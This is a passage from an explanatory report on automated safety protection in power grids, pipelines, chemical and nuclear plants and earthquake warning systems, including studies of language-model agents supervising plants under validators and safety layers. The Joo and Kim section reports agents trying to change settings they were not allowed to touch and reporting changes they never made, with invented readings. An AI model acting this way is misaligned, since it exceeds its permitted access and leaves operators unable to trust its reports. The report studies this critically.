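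Suppose, hypothetically, that a relay's backup setting is 100 ohms, so it trips the line when voltage divided by current falls below that. At 200,000 volts and 1,000 amperes, the result is 200 ohms and the relay does nothing. If other lines fail and the current rises to 1,900 amperes while the voltage sags to 180,000 volts, the result is about 95 ohms and the relay trips a line that has no fault.

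The load from Sammis–Star moved to other lines, and more relays tripped for the same reason. Within about seven minutes, some 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario had lost power. The relays had followed their settings, but the settings were wrong for an overload. An overloaded line takes minutes to heat up, which can give an operator time to reduce the load, but the backup relays disconnected the lines within seconds.

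People also had time to act before the relays did. The US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped would have prevented it. The operators had an hour after the first line failed. But the alarm software in the local utility's control room had stopped working at 2:14 pm, and the operators there hadn't noticed, so they took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy.

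North American rules now generally require that relays on major lines not trip at loads up to 150 per cent of the line's emergency rating. This makes unnecessary trips less likely, though it can shorten the distance over which a relay provides backup.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, less than 90 seconds after the first trips. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, it was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

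Voltage depends on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment in every cycle of alternating current without doing useful work. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that voltage falls when equipment absorbs reactive power and rises when equipment produces it. Voltage also rises when lines are lightly loaded, because they absorb less reactive power. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally.

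In the half hour before the blackout, the grid went through two periods of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung up and down. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. Both steps reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Operators also disconnected some reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and the voltage was within its limits.

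| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduced output by about 500 megawatts, and smaller units totalling 208 megawatts stopped or cut back. The voltage rose. |
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection tripped a transformer near Granada and disconnected 355 megawatts. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz tripped, with a loss of 727 megawatts. |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces tripped, with a loss of 928 megawatts. |
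| 12:33:19–12:33:22 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems began disconnecting customers. |
| 12:33:21 | Protection opened the alternating-current lines to France. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France tripped and the grid collapsed. |

Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage further, which tripped the next plant. Each disconnection made that plant safer but put the grid in more danger.

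The technology could have helped prevent this. Portugal already used wind and solar plants to control voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, notes that Spain's grid operator had identified the shortfall and was waiting for its regulator to approve new requirements.

### Which trips were premature

Spain permitted up to 435,000 volts on its 400,000-volt grid, and a plant was supposed to stay connected below that limit. Bialek points out that the voltage on the transmission grid did not exceed the limit until 12:33:18, after the three main groups of trips had removed 2,010 megawatts of generation.

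The investigators found several faults in the plants' overvoltage protection. At some plants, the voltage limit was lower than the rules allowed. Others tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) adds that some protection measured the voltage away from the plant's connection to the grid. The voltage at the measuring point can be too high even when it is acceptable on the main grid.

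T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections did not meet the requirements. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), counts at least nine. Neither figure measures what share of the lost power tripped prematurely. According to WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026), the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the 928-megawatt group had tripped, and the owners of plants with unexplained trips said they had no fault recordings. A log like the one in the chemical reactor's specification might have shown why those plants tripped.

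Even correct settings would have left very little margin. The grid could operate at up to 435,000 volts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435,000 or 440,000 volts, depending on their age. A plant with the lower limit could follow the rules and still disconnect just as the grid reached its permitted maximum.

The companies involved disagree about how to divide the blame. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, says it did not fail. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two large power companies paid for, emphasises persistent high voltages and more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. Spain's competition and energy regulator has opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the power companies.

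### Where Spain needed more automation

The power stations disconnected automatically, but the shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage had to be connected by hand. About 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

Connecting a reactor to counteract high voltage is a much better action to automate than disconnecting a power station. Its effect is mostly local, and an operator can reverse it. It can do harm if the voltage is already low, so the controller also needs a minimum voltage below which it won't connect one. The panel recommended automatic control of reactors, and its simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

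An earlier alert might also have helped. By 12:32 an operator had almost no chance of responding in time, but the first significant voltage swings had begun at about 10:30, and two hours might have been enough to bring another power station into service. *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025* finds that monitoring the voltage level alone is not enough to detect instability, and proposes control-room alarms based on how fast the voltage changes and on the pattern of its swings. This proposal was made in hindsight, so a grid operator would first have to check how often the alarms would sound on ordinary days.

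### Load shedding

When generation falls below demand, the frequency of the alternating current drops. If it drops too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage and the shortage gets worse. Automatic load shedding prevents this by cutting off some customers so that the rest keep their supply.

The relays act without human approval, but people have agreed the order and size of the cuts in advance. Under the EU's 2017 emergency code for electricity grids, countries in continental Europe start by disconnecting about 5 per cent of demand when the frequency falls from its normal 50 hertz to 49, and reach about 45 per cent at 48 hertz, in at least six steps. Frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, so relays hundreds of kilometres apart can follow the same plan without communicating.

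Suppose a grid with 20,000 megawatts of demand loses 3,000 megawatts of generation and has no reserves. The first step of load shedding cuts 5 per cent of demand, or 1,000 megawatts. If each later step cuts 8 per cent, the second brings the total to 2,600 megawatts, which is still too little. The third brings it to 4,200, which is 1,200 more than necessary, so generators then have to reduce their output. Smaller steps would overshoot less but might take too long to stop a rapid fall in frequency.

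In Spain and Portugal, load shedding worked as designed but could not prevent the blackout, because the plan was meant for a shortage of generation and the underlying problem was high voltage. Disconnecting customers raised the voltage further by removing equipment that absorbed reactive power and by reducing the load on the lines. Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout either.

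Disconnecting a neighbourhood makes a power shortage worse if its rooftop solar is generating more power than the neighbourhood uses. The panel recommended that load-shedding schemes take account of this generation. A scheme could, for example, block a disconnection when power is flowing from the neighbourhood to the grid. People need to review an action they approved in advance whenever the equipment it controls changes.

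Tripping the lines to France, by contrast, kept the failure from spreading to the rest of Europe. Cutting a connection can contain a cascade when it separates a failing area from a healthy one.

### Fast trips to prevent wildfires

Relays on the smaller lines that serve towns and houses often wait briefly after detecting a fault. The delay allows a fuse nearer the fault to blow first, so only one street loses power. But a line touching a branch can start a fire during the delay.

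California's large utilities have therefore made some of their relays faster and more sensitive when the fire risk is high. Pacific Gas and Electric's (PG&E's) version, called Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings, cuts the power within a tenth of a second. PG&E reported 80 per cent fewer ignitions on the 170 circuits where it used the settings in 2021, and says they now protect 44,000 miles of line and 2 million customers. In conditions where a fire was more likely to be destructive, PG&E (2025) reports 65 per cent fewer ignitions in 2024 than the average for 2018 to 2020.

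These before-and-after comparisons come from PG&E itself. Weather varies from year to year, and the company was also burying lines and strengthening poles, so the settings may not have caused the whole drop. But the drop is large enough that they probably prevented many fires.

The drawback is more outages. The state's utilities regulator counted more than 500 outages between late July and October 2021, affecting over 560,000 customers, or about 1,100 per outage. Some of the faults behind these outages would have cut power anyway, but probably to fewer customers.

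Suppose an outage costs each of 1,100 customers about $100, or $110,000 in all, and a destructive fire costs $1 billion. If the fast setting prevents 65 per cent of such fires, it is worthwhile when a fault would otherwise have more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of starting such a fire. That chance may be much higher in a dry, windy October than in a wet January, so the utility should change the setting with the weather. The 1,100 customers bear the cost of the outage, but everyone the fire might have reached benefits.

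Outages can also endanger people, for instance by stopping medical equipment at home or the pump on a well, so a threshold set by counting only fires would tend to cut power too often. In November 2024, Energy Safety (2024), the state office that reviews wildfire plans, told PG&E to evaluate the safety effects of the settings.

### San Bruno and the valve rule

PG&E also owned the gas pipeline that ruptured in San Bruno, California, on 9 September 2010. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the company took 95 minutes to stop the gas. Control-room staff received low-pressure alarms within minutes but were slow to recognise the rupture, and workers then had to drive to the valves and close them by hand. The board concluded that automatic or remotely controlled valves would have shortened the fire.

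An automatic valve closes when its sensors detect a sign of rupture, such as a rapid fall in pressure, while a remotely controlled valve closes on a command from the control room. Neither prevents the first explosion, so the debate about these valves is over the fire that follows.

Automatic valves do not depend on anyone recognising the rupture, which is a strong advantage after San Bruno. But they close when pressure falls quickly, and that can also happen for ordinary reasons, such as a surge in demand on a cold morning. A needless closure could leave thousands of homes without heating, and workers may have to visit each one to relight its appliances safely. If a company has 1,000 automatic valves and each closes needlessly once a century, it will average ten needless closures a year. Closing one valve also lowers the pressure beyond it, which could make the next one close.

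A controller can compare readings from several stations before closing a remote valve, which should reduce needless closures. But the controller may hesitate, and each minute of delay prolongs the fire. In an alert-then-act design, the monitor would alert the controller, then close the valve itself after perhaps ten minutes unless the controller had found another explanation for the fall in pressure. This suits the hazard because the harm grows with time, so closing the valve after a short delay still prevents some of it.

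The US rule lets companies choose between automatic and remotely controlled valves. *Pipeline Safety* (2022), from the federal pipeline regulator PHMSA, requires one or the other, or equivalent technology, on most new and entirely replaced onshore pipelines at least 6 inches in diameter. A federal court later struck down the requirement for gathering lines, which carry gas from wells, and PHMSA (2024) amended the regulations accordingly.

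The rule also requires operators to close the valves as soon as practicable and within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. It sets no fixed limit for identifying the rupture, which is where the staff at San Bruno lost much of their time. It also does not require companies to fit these valves to old pipelines that they leave in place. A company that relies on remote valves should therefore set its own deadline, counted from the first alarm.

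### What AI may do in a grid control room

The relays, load-shedding schemes and fast-trip settings described above follow limits that engineers chose, while learned systems on the grid mostly forecast and advise. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning that gives operators "real-time insights and recommendations" so that operators can make decisions faster.

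Interest in going further is growing partly because the job is getting harder. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of a white paper, running a grid in real time demands ever more attention, vigilance and abstract reasoning, which is leading many to consider AI. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a December 2025 presentation by NLR, a US national laboratory, still treated it as an open question whether a chatbot could be trustworthy enough to help control-room operators.

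As of late 2026, no North American or European regulator appears to have publicly approved a learned system to switch high-voltage transmission equipment unaided. North American reliability standards require grid operators to staff their real-time control positions with certified people. CISA's advice against using language models in safety decisions applies here too. The EU's AI Act would probably classify a learned system as high-risk if it switched grid equipment for safety.

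The blackouts suggest that a learned model could be useful sooner in a limited role. It could warn operators of unstable voltage while they still have time to start a power station, or estimate when the grid is so stressed that relays should use more secure settings. If regulators later allow the model to switch equipment, connecting reactors within fixed voltage limits would be a sensible first action.

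A monitor that can disconnect power stations or lines would need a cap, like the one on how many chemical reactors a shared monitor may trip. Separate software could limit how much power all copies of the model together may disconnect within a minute without a person's agreement. The cap should not apply to conventional relays, which still have to clear short circuits immediately. In Spain, the three main groups of trips removed 2,010 megawatts in 21 seconds, and no device tracked the total.

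## Chemical and nuclear plants

Operators of a chemical or nuclear plant can usually shut it down without harming anyone else, whereas disconnecting a power station can endanger the rest of a grid. A monitor in doubt about a chemical or nuclear plant can therefore fall back on a shutdown, an option it lacks with a grid or a ventilator. But shutting down and restarting a plant are among the most hazardous things its operators do.

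### Why operators try to recover before a trip

Engineers tune a plant's controllers for steady running. During a start-up, temperatures, pressures and levels pass through ranges where that tuning does not fit. Operators do many steps by hand, including some they may not have practised for months. They may have to bypass some trips temporarily, because a low-flow trip cannot distinguish a pump that has not started from one that has failed. A sudden stop causes different problems, such as half-reacted chemicals left in a vessel. In the invented reactor, a cold restart carries the same danger of unreacted feed as overcooling.

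A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Radioactive decay in the fuel initially gives off about 6 per cent of the heat that the reactor produced while running.

These risks should be counted in *S*, the cost of a trip. If one restart in 1,000 led to a $50 million accident, each trip at the invented reactor would cost an extra $50,000 on average. The threshold for tripping would rise from 8.7 to 9.5 per cent, assuming an operator who stops 90 per cent of real hazards. If one restart in 100 led to such an accident, *S* would double and the threshold would be 16 per cent.

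A successful recovery avoids the trip altogether. Suppose the operator knows that the cooling has failed. Tripping the reactor at once costs $500,000. The operator can instead try to restore the cooling and leave the automatic trip, which fails 1 time in 100, to act if the attempt fails. If the attempt works with probability *g* and costs nothing, the average cost without the relief valve is

(1 − *g*) × (0.99 × $500,000 + 0.01 × $50 million) = (1 − *g*) × $995,000

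Trying to recover is therefore worthwhile if it works more than about half the time, provided the trip stays fully available. If the attempt interferes with the trip and makes it fail 5 times in 100, recovery has to work 83 per cent of the time to be worthwhile.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure, but it then stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed.

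Two minutes later, emergency pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Within a few more minutes, the operators had cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission that investigated the accident concluded that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had left the flow alone. Instead, part of the core melted. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on health.

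The operators cut the flow because they had been trained not to let the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, fill completely with water. A full pressurizer would make the pressure hard to control. They also used the level in this tank to judge how much water was in the reactor, which had no level gauge of its own. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water.

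In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a former operator describes how staff at another plant, Davis-Besse, had turned off the same kind of emergency pumps eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, also following their instructions.

The automatic system was right in this case, but an AI agent with the operators' instruments and instructions could have made the same mistake they did. Therefore, neither a person nor an agent should be able to reduce emergency cooling until independent measurements confirm that the reactor has enough water. ONR's rule against disabling a safety system that is responding correctly has the same aim. The plant still needs some way to stop the pumps, because overfilling the circuit can also cause damage.

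A monitor could have helped more by diagnosing the problem. The pressure was falling while the water level in the pressurizer rose, the pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and water was collecting in the bottom of the building. Together, these signs pointed to an open valve. But the operators had received more than 100 alarms within minutes, and none indicated the cause. They stopped the leak after two hours and 22 minutes by closing a backup valve. An alert that read "relief valve probably open, close the backup valve" might have led them to close it much earlier.

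### Buncefield

*Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates Britain's major hazard sites, describes how automatic protection failed unnoticed at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 was filling with petrol. At 3:05 am its level gauge stuck, and the three alarms that used the gauge could not sound. A separate high-level switch should have closed the inlet valves, but it could not work because the installers had left out a padlock that held its test lever in position. They thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering.

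The tank overflowed at 5:37 am. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the vapour exploded just after 6. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves and did not always log the fault, so the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. The depot had two layers of protection on paper, but one was unreliable and the other did not work, so multiplying their nominal failure rates would have given a meaningless answer.

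The supervisors had also come to rely on the alarms to know when a tank was nearly full. They worked twelve-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours a week, and could view only one tank fully at a time on their single screen. The emergency stop button on that screen had never worked. To stop the delivery, they would have had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site.

An alert could have worked here because the hazard developed slowly. Fuel was entering the tank at about 550 cubic metres an hour, which added 1.5 per cent of its capacity every ten minutes. A monitor that compared the flow with the level could have reported the stuck gauge by 3:15, more than two hours before the tank overflowed. The COMAH Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauging software could raise such an alarm. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the depot's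 version already had a function for detecting discrepancies, but nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912.

The monitor would have needed the flow rate in that pipeline, which the supervisors could not see. It would also have needed the flows out of the tank, because a level can stay constant for a harmless reason, such as tankers drawing fuel.

The depot still needed a working high-level switch. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) puts the damage at more than $1.6 billion. If a needless stop cost $100,000 and nobody else would prevent an overflow, stopping the delivery would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an overflow was above 1 in 16,000. A simple switch is ideal for such a cheap, safe action, provided somebody tests it and leaves it in working order.

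### A language model above the control loops

At both sites, instrument readings were conflicting or incomplete, and people had to work out what was wrong. Alhazmi tested whether a language model could diagnose a problem before it triggers a plant's automatic shutdown. The tests used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant based on a real one, with 41 measurements and 12 adjustable controls. The simulated plant shuts down if the reactor's pressure or temperature gets too high, or if the liquid level in any of three vessels gets too high or too low.

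There were 13 scenarios, each run three times with different sensor noise. In five, the ordinary controllers were sufficient and the right response was to do nothing. In another five, ordinary control always ended in a trip. The remaining three required a product change that the ordinary controllers could not make.

The software called the model when a new alarm sounded and also every two hours, but never twice within 15 minutes. Each time, the model received a summary of the plant's condition, such as how soon each measurement would reach its limit. It could test an action in a simulation before returning one diagnosis and one action from these options:

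- change one of nine controller targets within fixed limits
- switch on one of two sets of protective controls that engineers had already designed
- run one of four approved procedures, such as cutting production by 25 or 50 per cent
- do nothing
- shut the plant down in an orderly way, which counted as a failure

The model could not move a valve directly. A separate program, the validator, checked the size, timing and number of the changes the model proposed. For changes to targets or protective controls, the validator also simulated the next six hours with and without the action. If the validator rejected a proposal, the model could revise it once.

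| Control | Episodes within limits | Episodes where the model named the cause | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | 24 of 39 | – | – |
| Engineered advanced control | 39 of 39 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 of 39 | 85% | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 of 39 | 82% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 77% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 74% | $0.07 |

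The engineered controller did as well as the best models. It also kept production higher than Sonnet-5 did, because Sonnet-5 ran the reactant feed about 19 per cent lower in the dangerous scenarios to stay further from the pressure limit. The fixed rule table also kept the plant within limits, so Sonnet-5's main advantage over it was diagnosis.

The diagnosis scores are somewhat generous because a model could give up to 12 diagnoses in an episode, and the episode counted as correct if any of them was right. The models' final diagnoses were less accurate. An operator who receives three different diagnoses in an hour still has to decide which one to believe.

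### How much the validator contributed

Alhazmi repeated the Sonnet-5 tests without the six-hour simulation check, then without any validator. The plant stayed within limits in all 39 episodes both times. In the original run, the simulation check had rejected no proposals and the simpler checks only three. The good results therefore did not depend on a validator filtering out bad proposals.

This does not make the validator unnecessary. The simpler checks rejected 27 proposals from GLM-5.2 and 13 from DeepSeek, and nobody repeated those tests without a validator. Even for Sonnet-5, 39 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The true uncertainty is larger because the episodes came from only 13 scenarios.

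The validator also missed the failures that did occur. Three of the 156 episodes with a model in charge ended in a trip:

- Sonnet-5 at low effort blamed a sticking valve for what was really an imbalance in the reactants.
- GLM-5.2 intervened in a disturbance that would have settled by itself, and drained a vessel.
- GLM-5.2 made a correct diagnosis, then replaced it with a wrong one and acted on that.

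Every action the models took in these episodes had passed the checks. The harm came from the sequence of actions, which a check on one action at a time could not catch. The validator's simulation also left out the actual disturbance, so it could predict that an unsafe action was safe.

Much of the safety came instead from protective controls that engineers had designed beforehand. In the dangerous scenarios, the model mainly had to recognise that it should switch them on. Alhazmi acknowledges that faults with no prepared remedy would be a harder test. The summary also mattered. When it did not state how far the product was from its target, Sonnet-5 left one of the three product changes uncorrected every time. Adding that figure solved the problem.

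The models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes where ordinary control was enough. Only one of those interventions caused a trip, but plants have far more harmless disturbances than dangerous ones. At one trip per 60 harmless disturbances, a plant with 50 of them a year would have about five needless trips every six years. One trip is too few to establish that rate, and it involved the model with the worst safety record of the four, but a buyer should ask how often a system causes needless trips.

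### Recovering from lost cooling

The invented reactor's fault develops much faster than those in Alhazmi's tests. In one of those tests, the alarm came nearly three hours into the run, and the plant would have tripped at about six hours. In the tests, each accepted action was assumed to take effect after three minutes, however long the model actually took to respond. At the invented reactor, the automatic trip comes only six minutes after the alarm. With at least 15 minutes between calls, the agent could make only one decision before the trip, with no chance to correct it.

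Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested a fault closer to the invented one. They simulated a stirred reactor whose cooling valve had stuck almost closed, and asked two small, older language models to choose new targets for temperature, liquid level and feed. The simulation check, limited retries and fallback worked as in the same group's tutorial. GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable answer in all ten runs, usually after about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four runs and failed in the other six despite feedback from the checker.

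A run took about 54 seconds on average with the better model, which would fit easily into the six minutes available at the invented reactor. But the researchers told the models which fault had occurred, so this time does not include the diagnosis. Their checker can also test a remedy only for faults that somebody has already modelled, because its simulation would not match a plant with an entirely new fault.

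In the tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend against using a language model when a set of rules already covers the problem, when the possible faults are few, or when the plant needs a response within milliseconds. By that standard, the fixed rule table's success in the Tennessee Eastman tests is a good argument for using rules to act and a language model to explain what is wrong. They also say the model should never have authority to execute an action. In their design, however, software can approve the action without a person's agreement, so in practice the agent and its checker share that authority.

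### Language models on a live plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language model agents change settings at a real plant in South Korea that dries and cools air for a test chamber. The plant uses commercial industrial machinery, but a mistake there would not cause an explosion. The agents had to raise either the humidity or the temperature of the chamber into a target range, and succeeded in 12 of 14 runs.

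A safety layer checked which setting each command would change, by how much and how often. It blocked 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen were for settings the agent was not allowed to change in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one made too large a change in a single step. The share of blocked commands exaggerates how badly the agents behaved, because the researchers had not told them which setting they could use. Still, the agents tried to change other parts of the plant that seemed relevant to the goal, and only the safety layer stopped them.

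The agents' accounts of their own actions were less reliable than their control of the plant. In at least four runs, they reported changes they had not made. One agent issued no command for over three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with invented confirmation readings. When it detected that the setting had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. With GLM-5.2, 24 to 68 per cent of the factual claims in a run were unsupported by the evidence available at the time, compared with 4 to 19 per cent with gpt-5.6-sol, a stronger model.

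An operator who relied on the agent's account could make the same kind of mistake as the operators at Three Mile Island, who took a signal telling a valve to close as proof that it had closed. The control screen should therefore show measured positions and the safety layer's log, and keep the agent's account separate. Joo and Kim also recommend treating the safety layer's log as the record of what happened.

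They also found that agents rarely looked up lessons from past faults, searching the operating journal in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials on the plant's recorded incidents. The agents did much better when the researchers put the relevant lesson in the prompt. Even if the supervisors at Buncefield had logged every stuck gauge, an agent with access to the log might never have read it. A plant should put known faults in the information the agent always receives.

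### What the rules allow

In the process industries, the rules are less restrictive for an agent outside the safety system than for one inside it. An agent that adjusts ordinary controls and leaves the automatic trip alone could fit within IEC 61511's tenfold limit on claimed risk reduction, and Alhazmi claims no safety integrity level for such an agent. A language model that replaced the trip would probably fall into ISO/IEC's Class III, which has no recognised route to approval, and using it this way would go against CISA's advice.

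Nuclear rules are stricter. The US regulator's preference for physics-based models and ONR's thirty-minute rule leave little room for an agent in the safety systems. An agent could still help operators diagnose a fault or find the right procedure, but none of these rules permits a language model to control a reactor. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) also concludes, from work on factory automation, that safety-critical conditions still require human intervention.

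The existing tests would not justify going further even if the rules allowed it. With only 15 dangerous episodes, Sonnet-5's true success rate could be as low as 82 per cent. At that rate, recovery is worth trying if the automatic trip remains intact, but not if the attempt makes the trip less reliable, which would require a success rate of 83 per cent. The 15 episodes were also variants of only five scenarios, and Alhazmi did not compare the model with human operators.

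The largest gap in Alhazmi's simulation is that it included no sensor or actuator faults. A stuck valve and a misleading light were central to Three Mile Island, and a stuck gauge started the accident at Buncefield. Before an agent adjusts a hazardous process, engineers should test it with frozen gauges, false position signals and safety devices left switched off. They should also include cases where the right decision is to stop trying to recover and trip the plant. None of the 156 episodes ended in an orderly shutdown, so the tests give no evidence that the models would choose one when they should.

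## Buildings, bridges, railways and dams

On a railway, on a bridge or below a dam, the safe action usually means stopping or moving members of the public. Unlike the staff of a chemical plant, who know what a shutdown means, the public have no training, and they may ignore an instruction if the last one was wrong. Serious failures are also so rare at any one site that its engineers may have no recording of one to test a monitor on.

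### How an earthquake warning gains time

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. Primary waves travel through rock at about 6 kilometres a second and do little damage. Secondary waves travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second and bring the strong shaking. Seismometers near the source detect the first primary waves, and a program estimates the earthquake's position and size. The warning then travels by cable and radio, far faster than either wave.

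Suppose the warning goes out eight seconds after the earthquake begins:

| Distance from the source | Strong shaking arrives after | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 6 seconds | None |
| 50 km | 14 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 100 km | 29 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 200 km | 57 seconds | 49 seconds |

The places that shake hardest therefore get the least warning, or none. Real warnings can also take longer than eight seconds. In April 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) issued its warning for a large earthquake 19.8 seconds after detecting the first waves, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20*. Secondary waves travel about 70 kilometres in that time.

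### Why trains brake by themselves and people only get an alert

A train at 270 km/h that slows by 3 km/h each second needs 90 seconds to stop. Twenty seconds of braking slows it to 210 km/h and removes about 40 per cent of its energy. If the driver spends ten of those seconds reading a message, the train loses only about half as much energy. The driver cannot check the warning from the cab, so waiting for a person delays the braking considerably without making the decision better informed.

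Japan's bullet trains, the Shinkansen, therefore brake automatically. In the March 2011 earthquake, a coastal seismometer triggered the brakes about 70 seconds before the strongest shaking, and no train carrying passengers derailed. In October 2004, an earthquake struck almost directly beneath the line in Niigata, and a train derailed at about 200 km/h, though nobody died. San Francisco's BART railway uses ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) warning system for the west coast. BART slows its trains to 26 miles an hour instead of stopping them, so that fewer passengers are stranded in tunnels.

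Stopping a lift is not enough to make it safe, because its passengers may be stuck between floors. An earthquake near Tokyo in July 2005 stopped about 64,000 lifts, and 78 of them trapped people. Since 2009 Japan has required new lifts to have a sensor that detects an earthquake's primary waves, so that the lift can go to the nearest floor and open its doors before the strong shaking arrives.

Unlike trains, which have to act on a forecast, gas valves can wait until strong shaking is measured. Leaking gas mostly starts fires after the shaking, so closing a valve twenty seconds early gains little, while closing it needlessly is expensive. After the 1995 Kobe earthquake, the gas company cut off about 860,000 customers and took nearly three months to reconnect them all. Household gas meters in Japan therefore shut off the gas only when their own sensors measure strong shaking. Waiting for a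 measurement is sensible wherever a few seconds make no difference to the outcome.

Machines can't move people to cover, so earthquake warning systems alert them instead. Taking cover is quick and easy, which justifies a low threshold. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explains that the minimum for sending phone alerts is a forecast of "weak" shaking. More than a million people received one for a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026). Many of them felt almost nothing, and the cry-wolf effect may make some of them slower to take cover next time.

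### Two false warnings

At 12:40 pm on 16 October 2026, JMA warned much of northern and central Japan of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake. AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026) lists the largest earthquake ever recorded as a magnitude 9.5, in Chile in 1960. The real earthquake was a magnitude 6.9 off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, and it released about 30,000 times less energy than a 9.9 would have. JMA had forecast shaking of up to 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale. The strongest shaking measured in Japan was 1, according to People's Daily Online's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026).

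TECH+'s *気象庁、取り消した緊急地震速報(警報)の理由を第2報で説明* (2026) reports JMA's explanation that the program applied a magnitude formula meant for earthquakes in and around Japan to one that was very far away. It then used a different position for the earthquake when it forecast the shaking, although both calculations should use the same one. The explanation doesn't involve machine learning, though learned models share the weakness. A check that the two positions matched would have been simple and added no delay.

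As well as alerting people, the warning activated the railway's earthquake protection and stopped the Tokaido Shinkansen between Shin-Yokohama and Toyohashi, according to FNNプライムオンライン's *「びっくりした」緊急地震速報取り消しで各地混乱* (2026), a Japanese television news report. JMA cancelled the warning after eight minutes, but the trains did not run again until about 1 pm.

Suppose the stop delayed 30,000 passengers by 20 minutes. If their time is worth $20 an hour, the delay would cost $200,000. If braking would prevent $1 billion of harm in a real derailment, the railway should stop its trains whenever the chance of such a derailment is above 1 in 5,000. An occasional false stop is therefore a poor reason to require a person's approval before the trains brake.

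The false alarm failed to reach phones on the Docomo network because the system misread unusual data, according to headlines in ケータイ Watch's *16日の緊急地震速報「M9.9」誤報の原因が明らかに、気象庁は緊急修正* (2026). In a real earthquake, the same fault could have left Docomo's customers with no warning on their phones.

In the American case, there was no earthquake at all. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. A Reuters report published by KSL, *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*, quotes the agency as saying this was probably the first entirely false earthquake report it had issued. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) describes phones buzzing hundreds of miles away.

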